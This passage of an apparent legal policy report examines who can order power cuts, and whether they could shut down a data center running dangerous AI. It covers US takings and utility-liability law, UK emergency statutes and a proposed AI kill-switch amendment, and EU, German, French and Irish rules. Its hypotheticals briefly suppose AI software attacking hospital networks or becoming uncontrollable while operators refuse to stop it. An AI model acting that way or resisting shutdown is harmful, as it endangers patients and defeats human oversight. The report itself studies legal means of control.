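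Dominion opens its breakers before the judge rules, but every tenant loses grid power and the attacks continue on generator power. The court order takes longer, but it affects only the servers causing the harm and applies regardless of their power source. If the operator still refuses to shut them down, the attorney general can ask the judge to authorize officers to enter and shut off the equipment, including the generators.

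The request to Dominion would be more useful at a site without adequate backup power, but useless at one that barely uses the grid. In May 2025, MLGW had a signed agreement requiring xAI to use less grid power at its first Memphis site when demand was high, but said it had no authority over the company's gas turbines (MLGW 2025). That July, MLGW was supplying only about 0.5 MW to the site of xAI's second supercomputer, Colossus 2, and none of it was for the supercomputer. Stopping the supercomputer would have required an order against xAI or the supplier of the supercomputer's power.

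## Who pays when power is cut off by order?

Customers who lose power usually bear the loss themselves and can seldom recover it from the government or the utility. Utilities and plant owners can often pass the costs of obeying a federal order on to customers. Different bodies of law govern government compensation, utility liability and the recovery of these costs, so a customer with no claim against the government may still have one against the utility.

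### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and the same rule binds states and cities. The owner normally sues for money after the taking, so a takings claim does not stop the shutdown.

The U.S. Supreme Court case closest to a power cut is *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931), which arose from the Niagara requisition of 1917. A paper mill had the right to draw 730 cubic feet of water per second from a power company's canal. The Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity the company could generate from the canal, including from the mill's share of the water. The mill was allowed to use up its stock, then had no water from February 7 to November 30, 1918. The shutdown cost it $304,685 in overhead.

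The government let the power company sell the electricity to private war industries and never took delivery itself. It later argued that it had only regulated those sales. The Court rejected this argument 6–3. Justice Holmes wrote that it was "hard to see what more the Government could do to take the use" after it had turned all the mill's water elsewhere.

The mill had an advantage over most electricity customers because its right to the water was real estate under New York law. An ordinary customer has only a right to service from the utility. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a favorable price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A data center that loses power because the government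 requisitions its utility's supply looks more like the steel buyer than the mill.

Two later wartime cases help the government when it wants to stop an activity rather than use the property. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court denied compensation to oil companies whose facilities in Manila the Army had destroyed to keep advancing Japanese forces from using them. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the War Production Board had closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The Court found no taking, largely because the government had not occupied or used the mines.

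Even the owner of a power plant can go uncompensated. In *United States v. Willow River Power Co.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for generating capacity that a hydroelectric plant lost when a federal navigation project raised the river.

### How courts would judge a shutdown today

Courts first ask whether the government has physically taken property, for itself or someone else, or has only restricted how the owner uses it. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a small physical taking requires compensation. For most restrictions on use, courts apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), considering the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

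A short shutdown would usually fall under the second test, under which owners seldom win. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Federal appeals courts also rejected takings claims from businesses that had to close during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The government may have another defense if it acted to prevent a disaster. Under the old doctrine of public necessity, officials did not have to pay the owner of a house they destroyed to stop a fire from spreading. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), landowners sued after the Forest Service burned their timber while fighting wildfires. A federal appeals court let the suit continue because the government had to show an actual emergency and an imminent danger that made its response necessary.

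Courts have not settled how far this defense reaches. Another appeals court used it in 2023 to deny compensation to Vicki Baker, a Texas homeowner whose house police had wrecked while pursuing an armed fugitive. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in 2024, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that it raised an important question the Court had not resolved. The same question could arise if officials damaged servers while forcing their way into a data center.

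### A ten-day shutdown

Suppose officials order a 100 MW data center to shut down for ten days. Each day it loses $3 million in revenue and saves $200,000 in operating costs, so its net loss over the ten days is $28 million.

First, treat the order as a requisition. The data center has its own power plant, and the government sends the plant's output to a weapons factory. Just compensation normally covers the market value of the property taken, not the owner's lost profits. If electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the calculation is:

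payment = 100 MW × 24 hours × 10 days × $50 = $1.2 million

That is about 4% of the loss. The data center could compare itself to the paper mill and argue that the government also took the use of its building and machines. But the Court in *International Paper* did not set the amount due, so the case does not establish that an owner can recover the full cost of a shutdown.

Now suppose the government has no use for the power and issues the same order because a program on the site's computers is dangerous. The owner can resume work in ten days and, if the whole property is worth $1 billion, has lost 2.8% of its value. The order would probably not be a taking under *Penn Central*, even if the government did not argue necessity. The owner's case would be weaker still if running the program was a public nuisance, because nobody has a property right to maintain one.

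| Type of order | Likely compensation for the data center |
|---|---|
| Requisition of power from the data center's own plant | About $1.2 million |
| Requisition of power that the data center would have bought from a utility | Probably nothing |
| Shutdown for safety | Probably nothing |

Officials therefore have a financial reason to call an order a safety measure. A court would probably disregard that label if the electricity went straight to a weapons factory.

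If officials were wrong about the danger, the necessity defense could fail, but the owner would still have to show that the shutdown was a taking. If a governor in California or Texas commandeered the site instead, state law would require payment.

Traditionally, the government did not owe compensation for unauthorized acts by its officials, because those acts were not considered its own. The government raised this defense against the paper mill, but Holmes rejected it, writing that "the doubt is rather late." In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court let landlords pursue a takings claim over the pandemic ban on evictions, although the Supreme Court had found that the agency behind the ban probably lacked authority for it. The appeals court reasoned that the officials had acted in good faith within their ordinary duties. A customer might therefore be able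 to seek compensation for an energy secretary's order even after a court struck it down, if the order took property.

### Can customers sue the utility?

Utilities' tariffs commonly excuse them from paying for interruptions unless they were grossly negligent or acted willfully. Regulators accept these limits because a single blackout can harm millions of people, and customers would eventually pay the damages through higher rates. Gross negligence is hard to prove, but after New York City's 1977 blackout, a jury found Consolidated Edison grossly negligent, and a grocery chain recovered its losses.

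Even then, some victims could not recover damages. Julius Strauss fell on a dark staircase in his apartment building during the same blackout. He paid Consolidated Edison for his apartment's electricity, but his landlord paid for the electricity on the stairs. In 1985 New York's highest court ruled that the utility therefore owed him no duty of care in the building's common areas. Tenants in a colocation data center could face the same obstacle, since the utility usually sells power to the building's operator. They would have to rely on their contracts with the operator, which may excuse outages caused by government orders.

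In California, Anthony Gantner sued PG&E for up to $2.5 billion on behalf of customers who lost power in the 2019 wildfire shutoffs. He argued that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its lines for years. In November 2023, the California Supreme Court unanimously held in *Gantner v. PG&E* that state law barred the suit because awarding damages would interfere with the California Public Utilities Commission's supervision of shutoffs.

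The court did not decide whether PG&E's tariff would also have protected the company. Gantner had not accused PG&E of breaking the commission's shutoff rules, so a customer who could prove a violation might have a better case. The ruling also depends on how closely the commission regulates wildfire shutoffs, so it would be less help to a utility that disconnected a data center over a dangerous program, which the commission does not regulate.

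### Lawsuits over the Texas outages

Texans who lost power in February 2021 sued nearly everyone involved, from the grid operator to the companies that owned the power plants. Most of the important rulings so far have favored the defendants.

In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that ERCOT, a private nonprofit, has sovereign immunity, which protects a government from being sued without its consent. The majority reasoned that ERCOT performs a public function under the state's control. The dissenters thought a private corporation should not receive this protection. The cases concerned electricity prices and forecasts rather than blackouts, but the ruling also makes it much harder to sue ERCOT over an outage. Grid operators elsewhere cannot count on their courts to grant the same immunity, and they rely mainly on liability limits in their FERC-approved tariffs.

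That December, a Texas appeals court dismissed claims against companies that generate power. It ruled that they had no duty to keep electricity flowing to retail customers, because they sell in a wholesale market and have no direct relationship with households.

The companies that opened the breakers had less protection. Under their tariffs, they are not liable for ordinary negligence but can be liable for gross negligence, and customers alleged that they had failed to rotate the blackouts and had cut power to gas facilities. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally created a nuisance. It also found the allegations of gross negligence insufficient, but let the customers rewrite them. The companies can cite ERCOT's instruction to defend cutting power, but it is a weaker defense for their choice of circuits, which ERCOT left to them.

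### Recovering the cost of a federal order

When companies cannot agree on who pays for a section 202(c) order, the dispute goes to FERC under the Department of Energy's rules. The U.S. Code allows compensation for any party the order affects. The section does not provide for payment from the U.S. Treasury, so customers usually pay the cost through their electricity bills.

Under Section 215A, FERC must create a way for companies to recover substantial costs they prudently incur to protect the wider grid, if they cannot recover them through ordinary rates or market prices. If an order protects the supply to a critical defense facility, the facility's owner or operator must pay the full extra cost. Neither rule entitles a disconnected customer to its lost profits.

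A data center that has to run its own generators falls between these categories. The law firm Balch & Bingham's article *Federal Power Act § 202(c)* raises but does not settle whether such sites should be compensated. The owner could argue that it is a party affected by the order and should receive at least the cost of its fuel. The firm says the answer in Texas would depend on state rules.

### The bill for the Campbell plant

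Most evidence on cost recovery under section 202(c) comes from orders to keep power plants open. Consumers Energy and MISO found no provision in MISO's tariff that would cover the cost of keeping the Campbell plant available, but PJM has adopted a standing rule for plants under federal orders.

FERC's *Order on Complaint* (2025) spread the cost across MISO's northern and central regions in proportion to demand. A supplier with 5% of the demand there would pay about 5% of the cost left after subtracting what the plant earned by selling power. Great River Energy, a cooperative, objected that its customers lived hundreds of miles away and got no benefit. Michigan's attorney general wanted to include MISO's southern region. FERC followed the Department of Energy's description of where the emergency was.

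That order decided only how to divide the costs. In January 2026, Consumers Energy (2026) asked FERC to approve the actual costs of the first 90-day order, including those incurred by two minority owners. The request drew comments from as far away as the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission.

Estimates of the total cost vary widely. *DOE Reups Campbell Coal Plant Emergency Ops; Losses Top $135M* (Cook, 2026) reported in February that losses had passed $135 million. Consumers Energy's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the net cost had been $43 million so far, which the challengers considered much too low, according to Inside Climate News. By November the company said it had spent more than $300 million, Walton reported. The figures may differ partly because some subtract the plant's earnings and others don't.

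In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit vacated, or canceled, the first order keeping a Michigan coal plant open. Kiefer (2026) reported an estimate of $117 million over several years for Wisconsin customers' share of the cost of keeping it open (*Court ruling spares Wisconsin ratepayers costs of keeping Michigan coal plant open*). The headline's claim that they were spared this cost was premature, because Consumers Energy kept complying with a later order (House, 2026, *Court strikes Trump order that forced Michigan coal plant to stay open*).

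The ruling also did not say who should bear the costs the first order had already caused. In 2025, FERC had declined to decide what would happen if a court found the order unlawful, but it told parties they could preserve their arguments for refunds. FERC made customers pay because the department said there was an emergency in their region. The court has rejected the department's basis for saying so, which gives those customers a good argument for refunds.

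Consumers Energy reasonably answers that it had planned to close the plant and kept it open only because the government ordered it to. If customers do not pay, the company may have to absorb the loss or bring a takings claim against the United States. That would punish a company for obeying an order before a court had ruled on it.

In a separate dispute involving MISO utilities, a federal appeals court let FERC order refunds for a period much longer than the usual 15 months because FERC was correcting its own mistake, Utility Dive reported. The ruling offers only some guidance for Campbell, where the mistake was the Energy Department's. FERC may prefer to wait until the D.C. Circuit acts on the department's request for a rehearing.

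### Would a utility obey a doubtful order?

A utility that obeys a routine load-shedding instruction usually faces no liability if it does so competently, and refusing could bring a federal penalty. An official's order to disconnect one named customer is riskier to obey. The utility would be cutting the power deliberately, so a tariff that excuses only ordinary negligence might not protect it. If the order turned out to be invalid, the data center in the example could sue for $28 million.

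Federal statutes give utilities only limited protection from liability for obeying an emergency order. The environmental waiver in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act protects a company that obeyed an order even if a court later sets the order aside. Section 215A adds protection for a company that violates the Act itself in obeying an order, unless it acts with gross negligence. Neither section expressly bars customers from suing over lost business.

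California's wildfires show how strongly liability can affect these decisions. Courts there have held utilities liable for fires started by their equipment even without proof of negligence, and PG&E agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with fire victims during its bankruptcy. After *Gantner*, cutting the power carries much less legal risk than leaving it on. With a dangerous machine in a customer's building, the utility has an incentive to leave the power on, because it would rarely be liable for what the machine did but could be liable for disconnecting it by mistake.

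Companies respond differently to this kind of pressure. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration asked telephone companies to help with surveillance without court orders. Several reportedly agreed, while Qwest refused because it doubted the requests were legal. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the companies that had helped, and Congress granted those companies immunity in 2008.

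A cautious utility would therefore ask for a written order that names the statute and the site. It might also ask the government to cover any damages, though officials generally cannot promise unlimited payments without Congress's approval. Utilities have reason to insist on a written order because in the Niagara case, according to the paper mill's lawyers, the government eventually argued that the mill should have sued the power company.

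## Who can order power cuts in the United Kingdom?

In Great Britain, the grid operator can order power cuts on its own authority when supply suddenly falls short, and ministers can order them in a longer shortage. Ministers could probably also use a general emergency law to shut down a dangerous site when electricity is plentiful. No federal official in the United States clearly has such a power. Northern Ireland has its own rationing rules, set out in NIE Networks' *Electricity Supply Emergency Code Northern Ireland*.

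### The grid operator's own powers

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, balances electricity supply and demand across Great Britain. Its authority to cut off customers comes from the Grid Code, the technical rules that companies accept when they connect to the transmission network. The code lists several ways to reduce demand, which NESO calls "demand control." NESO can instruct the companies that own the local wires to reduce demand or, in an emergency, to disconnect customers immediately. Those companies can also disconnect customers on their own initiative.

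Relays on the British grid start disconnecting customers, without anyone's instruction, if the frequency falls from its normal 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz. On August 9, 2019, a gas-fired plant and an offshore wind farm lost output almost simultaneously after a lightning strike. The relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers, and the local companies restored their power within an hour.

These cuts can disconnect critical sites. According to a proposal to amend the Grid Code, NESO's timetable for cutting 20% to 40% of demand prevented companies from using the government's rationing plan, which spares such sites. A company that spared them anyway risked breaking the code. The rules now allow companies to protect these sites at some stages where technically feasible, but NESO warns that nobody can guarantee protection.

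If NESO sees a shortage coming at least eight hours ahead, it can use a gentler procedure called the Demand Control Rotation Protocol, in which the local companies cut off customers in turn and try to spare listed sites. The companies don't need emergency powers from the government, so they can start while ministers are still deciding whether to act.

### Three emergency laws

In a shortage lasting days or weeks, ministers would use the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026). The code describes how to share out electricity, but the legal force would come from the Energy Act 1976 or the Electricity Act 1989. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a separate law for emergencies of all kinds.

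| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Parliament's role | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Code | Operating problems on the grid | NESO or a local network company | None | As long as the problem lasts |
| Energy Act 1976, section 3 | An actual or threatened emergency "affecting fuel or electricity supplies" | The monarch, on ministers' advice, by an Order in Council; the energy secretary then issues the detailed orders | Both Houses must approve within 28 days | 12 months, which both Houses can renew |
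| Electricity Act 1989, section 96 | An emergency that, in the minister's opinion, is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies; or a need to secure electricity installations | The energy secretary, after consulting the company | Receives a copy, unless the minister thinks disclosure would harm national security or commercial interests | No fixed limit |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | A threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or to security from war or terrorism | The monarch, on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | Both Houses must approve within seven days of receiving the regulations | 30 days, but ministers can make new regulations |

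The *Energy Act 1976* gives ministers the most direct control over customers' electricity. Once an Order in Council is in force, the energy secretary can regulate or prohibit the "production, supply, acquisition or use" of electricity. The secretary can also tell a business not to use it for certain purposes or at certain times. Because the Act covers production as well as use, an order could include a company's own generators. The Act also lets the secretary excuse suppliers from their contracts, which would reduce the fear of lawsuits that might make an American utility hesitate.

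The 28-day limit doesn't count any period when the House of Commons is adjourned for more than four days, so an Order made at the start of a six-week summer break could last about ten weeks without a vote. Under the 2004 Act, by contrast, Parliament has to return within five days.

Section 96 of the *Electricity Act 1989* is probably the quickest of the three laws to use in a shortage, since the minister only has to consult the company and give it a direction. The company must obey even if that conflicts with its other duties under the Act. But the section applies only to companies that have an electricity license or an exemption that lets them generate or supply power without one. A data center that only buys electricity is not covered, though one with its own generators might count as an exempt generator.

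### The Three-Day Week

Britain's best-known electricity restrictions applied to customers' use of power. In late 1973, Arab oil producers cut exports, and British coal miners refused to work overtime. Most of the country's electricity came from coal, so the government wanted to make coal stocks at power plants last through the winter.

Parliament passed the *Fuel and Electricity (Control) Act 1973* on December 6 to give ministers temporary control over the supply and use of electricity. Prime Minister Edward Heath's government used it to limit most businesses to three specified days of electricity a week from January 1, 1974. The exceptions included hospitals, food shops and newspapers. The restrictions ended in March, after Heath lost an election and the new government settled with the miners.

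During an earlier miners' strike, in February 1972, the electricity boards had cut off whole areas in turn. The Three-Day Week saved power without disconnecting anyone, but it relied on businesses to obey. Some offices kept working by candlelight, which was legal because the order restricted the use of electricity, not work itself.

The 1976 Act made these powers permanent, and the current code still expects ministers to use both consumption limits and power cuts. Ministers could order businesses to reduce their consumption by a set percentage and have suppliers report on the largest users. The UK Government considers it impractical to enforce such limits on households, so it relies on switching off their power.

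### How a rota disconnection works

"Rota" is a British term for a schedule of turns. The code divides the customers in each local network into 18 groups, called load blocks, each with about 5% of demand. The blocks are lettered A to U, leaving out F, I and O. A cut nominally lasts three hours.

In a long shortage, a typical day would go like this:

1. The energy secretary, advised by NESO and the industry, decides that cuts are necessary and directs the network companies to make them. The companies must be ready within 24 hours.
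2. By 2 p.m., NESO tells the energy department how many blocks it expects to switch off the next day.
3. By 3 p.m., the department confirms an outline plan. Customers can look up their block by postcode.
4. By 5:30 p.m., NESO sends the companies exact times, after trying to reduce the number of cuts.
5. The first cuts begin at 12:30 a.m. The companies stagger the switching to avoid a sudden jump in demand. When nine blocks go off and nine come back, the changeover can take an hour.

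So the exact schedule might reach the companies only seven hours before the first cut. NESO can also change it during the day.

The code has 18 levels of disconnection, and the level is the number of blocks off at any time. At level 4, companies would cut about 20% of demand. A household's expected time without power is:

hours off per week = 168 × level ÷ 18

At level 4 this comes to about 37 hours. The code's own timetable gives block A 36 hours, mostly in the first half of the week:

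| Day | When block A has no power at level 4 |
|---|---|
| Monday | 12:30–3:30 a.m., 6:30–9:30 a.m., 12:30–3:30 p.m. |
| Tuesday | 12:30–3:30 a.m., 9:30 a.m.–12:30 p.m., 6:30–9:30 p.m. |
| Wednesday | 3:30–6:30 a.m., 9:30 a.m.–12:30 p.m., 3:30–6:30 p.m. |
| Thursday | 6:30–9:30 p.m. |
| Friday and Saturday | None |
| Sunday | 12:30–3:30 a.m., 9:30 a.m.–12:30 p.m. |

The government thinks a shortage at the morning and evening peaks is more likely than one that lasts all day. For that case, the code has a simpler plan in which companies cut blocks in alphabetical order and resume where they last stopped. If they cut blocks A and B one evening, they start with C the next time. At two blocks an evening, nobody would lose power twice in nine evenings.

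### Planning for the winter of 2022–23

The government and industry prepared to use the code after Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022. Britain generates much of its electricity from gas and imports some through undersea cables, so a cold week with little wind across Europe could have left it short of power. That October, the electricity supplier SmartestEnergy (2022) published a page explaining the code to customers because the official winter forecast included possible shortages.

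In the Energy Networks Association's *How planned emergency power cuts would work*, the network companies told the public to expect about three hours a day without power in an emergency, which corresponds to slightly more than level 2. A shortage of 20% of demand would have meant outages nearly twice as long.

Britain got through the winter without rota cuts, but the government reviewed its *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* in 2023 and published the results in April 2026. The energy department's emergency team previously drew up the outline plan. NESO now does this in consultation with that team. The review also led to the Grid Code change on critical sites.

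### Does the code protect data centers?

In September 2024, the government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, alongside power stations and water systems. It promised them more help against cyberattacks and other disruptions but did not exempt them from power cuts. A site can keep its supply during rota power cuts only if it is on a separate list of protected sites.

The code sorts eligible sites into four tiers. The top tier is energy infrastructure, and the second is major hospitals. The third includes emergency control rooms, waterworks, prisons and "data centres which are vital to the operation of Essential Services." The fourth covers heavy industry that would suffer expensive damage or take more than 12 hours to restart.

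A data center in the third of these tiers still needs a government department to sponsor its application. It must show that it can't install backup generation, or can't keep essential services going on backup generation alone. It also needs its own circuit, or one shared with very few other customers, although the energy department can make exceptions. Once on the list, it must reduce its consumption during a rota to what its critical work requires.

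The backup test probably excludes most data centers, since they have generators that can easily run for three hours. A bill before Parliament in 2026 would regulate larger data centers as essential services, according to a Lords debate in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. That might help them qualify for the right tier, but they would still have to explain why their generators were not enough.

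Being on the list would not protect a data center from a shutdown ordered for another reason, and its separate circuit would make the shutdown easier to carry out.

### Could ministers act when electricity is plentiful?

Suppose the software in the Virginia example, which was breaking into hospital computers, were running in Slough, a town west of London with many data centers. The grid is working normally, and the operator refuses to stop.

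The 1976 Act would be of little use. An Order in Council requires an emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies, and its purpose must be to give the government "exceptional powers for controlling the sources and availability of energy." An attack on hospitals meets neither condition. A minister might instead try the standing power to restrict electricity use "for the purpose of conserving energy," since turning off a data center saves electricity. But in *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), Britain's highest court held that ministers must use a statutory power for the purposes Parliament intended. The minister would also have to consult representatives of suppliers and consumers first.

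The 1989 Act offers a better argument, because its definition of a civil emergency includes one that, in the minister's opinion, "may be likely" to disrupt electricity supplies. If the software had already probed a power company's network, a minister could reasonably form that opinion and direct the local company to disconnect the site. If it had attacked only hospitals, a court might find the opinion irrational. Disconnecting the site would also leave its generators running.

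The 2004 Act fits the case much better. Under *Part 2 Emergency powers*, an event can threaten human welfare if it may cause loss of life or disrupt health services, communications, or the supply of money or energy. The definition does not require a problem with the electricity supply.

Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They could let an official order the network company to open its breakers and the operator to switch off its servers and generators. They could also authorize the government to seize or destroy the equipment. The government's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the Act's list of purposes is not exhaustive. The regulations must be in writing, but they can allow officials to give orders orally, which would save time if the government had already drafted the regulations.

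The minister can make emergency regulations only if the emergency is happening or about to happen, the need for them is urgent, and the measures are proportionate. If an existing law would work, the minister needs a reason not to rely on it, such as the risk of serious delay. The Act allows the government to take property without compensation, but the regulations cannot override the Human Rights Act, so an owner could challenge a seizure without payment. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying the regulations is only three months.

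Timing is the hardest problem if the danger is uncertain. Under the Act, a situation that "threatens" serious damage already counts as an emergency, even if the damage is not imminent, so a minister could act before the first patient died. The minister would find it much harder to justify shutting down a company because some scientists thought its next AI system might become uncontrollable. A court would ask what evidence there was of a threat and why Parliament could not pass a law in the ordinary way.

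No government has tested the limits of the powers in Part 2. Ministers did not use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new Act.

### The proposed kill switch

Some members of Parliament want a law written for this kind of danger. One of them told the Commons in June that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Britain does lack a standing procedure or equipment for this, but the remark leaves out what ministers could do under the 2004 Act.

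*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system in it, in a catastrophic emergency. The order would go to the site's operator, so backup power would not defeat it. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and practice using it. If they disobeyed, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could go to the High Court.

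The amendment was supposed to cover the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, but it requires an existing breach of a computer network. The breach must be at least partly caused by an AI system already available to many people in Britain or to essential services. A dangerous system still in training would probably not qualify, so the 2004 Act might be more useful against it.

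Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government opposed the idea in September. It argued that blocking AI models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good objection for dangerous systems running abroad, but not for those running in Britain.

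The bill was close to becoming law by early December. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to take it up again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The main changes the article describes are duties to report cyberattacks and warn customers, and it does not mention a shutdown power.

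## Who can order power cuts in the European Union?

In the European Union, national grid operators and governments order power cuts. EU law governs how they prepare, which customers they consider protecting and how they help neighboring countries. As of December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could not order a utility to disconnect anyone.

The EU's electricity rules deal only with threats to the power supply. Officials would need to use national law to shut down a dangerous machine when the grid is working normally. In Germany and France, general police powers look more useful for this than energy laws.

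### The rules for grid operators

Most of continental Europe shares one synchronized grid, so a sudden shortage in one country slows generators across the grid. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) therefore sets common emergency rules. It required every transmission operator to design a "system defence plan" by December 18, 2018.

Part of the plan is automatic. When the frequency on the continental grid falls from its normal 50 Hz to 49 Hz, relays must start by disconnecting at least 5% of each country's total load. By 48 Hz they must have disconnected about 45%, in at least six steps.

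Europe needed relays like these on November 4, 2006, before the current rules existed. A German operator had switched off a power line over the River Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. Other lines overloaded, the grid split into three parts, and relays cut off about 15 million households in western Europe. The operator had misjudged where the power would flow once the line was off; there was no electricity shortage or fault in the line. The same risk exists whenever someone de-energizes a major line for reasons unrelated to the grid.

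Operators can also cut load manually to relieve overloaded lines or raise low voltage, or when help from neighboring operators has not ended a shortage. The operator tells each distribution company how much load to cut, and the company must comply without undue delay. The operator normally has 30 days to explain the decision to its national regulator.

The plan must include a list of "high priority" users, with special conditions for disconnecting and reconnecting them. Under the regulation, each country decides who belongs on the list, so a data center could qualify in one country but not in another.

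### The rules for a longer crisis

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/941* (2019) covers crises that operators cannot handle alone. Each country names a ministry or regulator as its "competent authority", which declares an electricity crisis after consulting the grid operator. A crisis is a present or imminent "significant electricity shortage", or a situation in which customers cannot be supplied.

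Each country decides how large a shortage must be to count as an electricity crisis. The European Commission's *Reviewing the application of Regulation (EU) 2019/941* (2025) reports that the Commission often had to ask governments to clarify their definitions and explain when they would use compulsory measures. If a government has not settled these points in advance, companies cannot easily predict when it might cut off their power.

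Declaring a crisis puts the country's risk-preparedness plan into effect. The plan must set out when and how operators will shed load and which groups of customers are entitled to protection. Governments may use forced disconnection only as a last resort, but they do not have to try every voluntary measure first if it is evident that such measures will not be enough. The cuts must be "necessary, proportionate, non-discriminatory and temporary", but the regulation sets no maximum number of days. Afterward, the authority must report how much load it cut by force and how much customers gave up voluntarily.

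Countries must also help each other where they are technically able, and the country that receives help must pay for it. Suppose France asks Belgium for 200 MW for five hours when electricity costs €400 per MWh. Belgium frees up the power by shutting down a factory, which is entitled to €150,000 under Belgian law. France would owe:

payment = 200 MW × 5 hours × €400 + €150,000 = €550,000

France would also pay the transmission costs. It would pay Belgium rather than the factory, because the regulation mainly governs payments between countries. Whether a disconnected customer receives anything depends on national law and on the fundamental rights that EU law protects.

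The European Commission found that the agreements required for this mutual aid were largely missing from the national plans. Nine plans listed possible measures that governments had not yet agreed on, and 15 cited existing arrangements between grid operators in too little detail. A country must help even without an agreement, but the two governments would have to negotiate terms during the crisis.

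### Could Brussels order cuts?

The EU came closest to ordering cuts in October 2022, after Russia reduced gas deliveries. The Council, which represents the national governments, required each country to lower its electricity use by at least 5% on average during selected peak hours that winter. Each government chose how to meet the target.

The European Commission has since reviewed the rules, announcing an evaluation of the gas and electricity regulations in January, ahead of a revision (*Commission publishes “fitness check” on EU laws*, 2026). In September, Euronews reported on plans that would have given the Commission more direct control (*Brussels seeks power to order electricity demand cuts in energy crisis*, 2026).

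The Commission published its proposal on December 2. It would merge the gas and electricity rules and have each country write a single crisis plan for both, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, enerji arz güvenliğini güçlendirmek için yeni kurallar önerdi*. It would also create a class of "protected electricity customers", such as households, hospitals and schools, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU energy security overhaul amid ‘dangerous times’* (2026). Neither account mentions a power for the Commission to order cuts in electricity demand. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so the 2019 regulation remains in force.

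### Germany

Section 13 of Germany's Energy Industry Act makes the country's four transmission operators responsible for keeping the grid secure. They must first try measures such as switching lines or paying companies to change their output or consumption. If these are not enough, they may cut customers' supply or require distribution companies to do so. The danger must be to the grid itself, such as an overloaded line or a frequency they cannot keep stable. If the conditions for a cut are met, the operator does not have to compensate customers for their financial losses.

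The government's own powers come from the Energy Security Act, whose first version dates from the 1973 oil crisis. The government used that version to ban most private driving on four Sundays. Under the current Act and a 1982 electricity ordinance, rationing would work like this:

1. The federal cabinet formally finds that the energy supply is disrupted or in immediate danger, and that the market cannot fix the problem in time.
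2. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy companies, takes on the role of federal "load distributor".
3. The agency orders companies to generate or deliver electricity. It can also tell customers how much they may take and what they may use it for, or exclude them from supply altogether.

The German ordinance allows the agency to exclude a customer, a power that section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act does not provide. The ordinance also covers both generation and use, so the agency could probably restrict a data center's own generators. But the agency may act only as far as necessary to meet vital needs for electricity, so it cannot use the ordinance against a dangerous machine when there is enough power for everyone.

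No German government appears to have activated the ordinance. In September 2022, the government used another part of the Act to restrict illuminated advertising at night and heating in public buildings.

A customer can challenge the agency's order in court, but the challenge does not automatically suspend the order. The Act provides compensation if an order amounts to expropriation, and it can help a business whose survival is at risk. A data center that lost a few days' revenue would probably qualify for neither.

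### France

RTE, the French transmission operator, decides when the grid needs load shedding and how much. Enedis, which runs most of the local networks, opens the switches. A ministerial order of July 5, 1990 governs which customers should keep their power:

- hospitals, clinics and laboratories where an outage would endanger lives, and other sites whose sudden shutdown would put people in serious danger
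- signals and street lighting essential for safety
- industrial plants that an outage would damage, especially those important to national defense

Prefects, who represent the national government in each département, draw up the local lists. They can also make a supplementary list of customers who come next for any power left over. The order doesn't name data centers, so an operator would have to persuade the prefect that its site fits one of these categories.

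France prepared to use the lists in the winter of 2022–23, when many of its nuclear reactors were out of service. The government planned cuts of no more than two hours at the morning and evening peaks, and said residents could check the day before whether their address would be affected. It expected about 40% of the population to avoid the cuts, largely because they shared a line with a priority site. RTE did not need to order any cuts that winter.

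A company can ask an administrative court to suspend an official decision, and in the most urgent cases the judge has 48 hours to rule. That would be too late to stop a two-hour cut. Enedis pays a standard penalty for outages of more than five hours, so customers would not have received it for the shorter cuts planned in 2022.

### Ireland

Data centers used about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, so EirGrid, the transmission operator, has a special procedure for them called mandatory demand curtailment. When a shortage threatens, EirGrid can instruct large users on the transmission network to take less from the grid before homes lose power. Most data centers can comply by starting their backup generators. If the shortage continues, EirGrid turns to controlled outages, which NewsIreland.EU describes as a last resort after a series of alerts.

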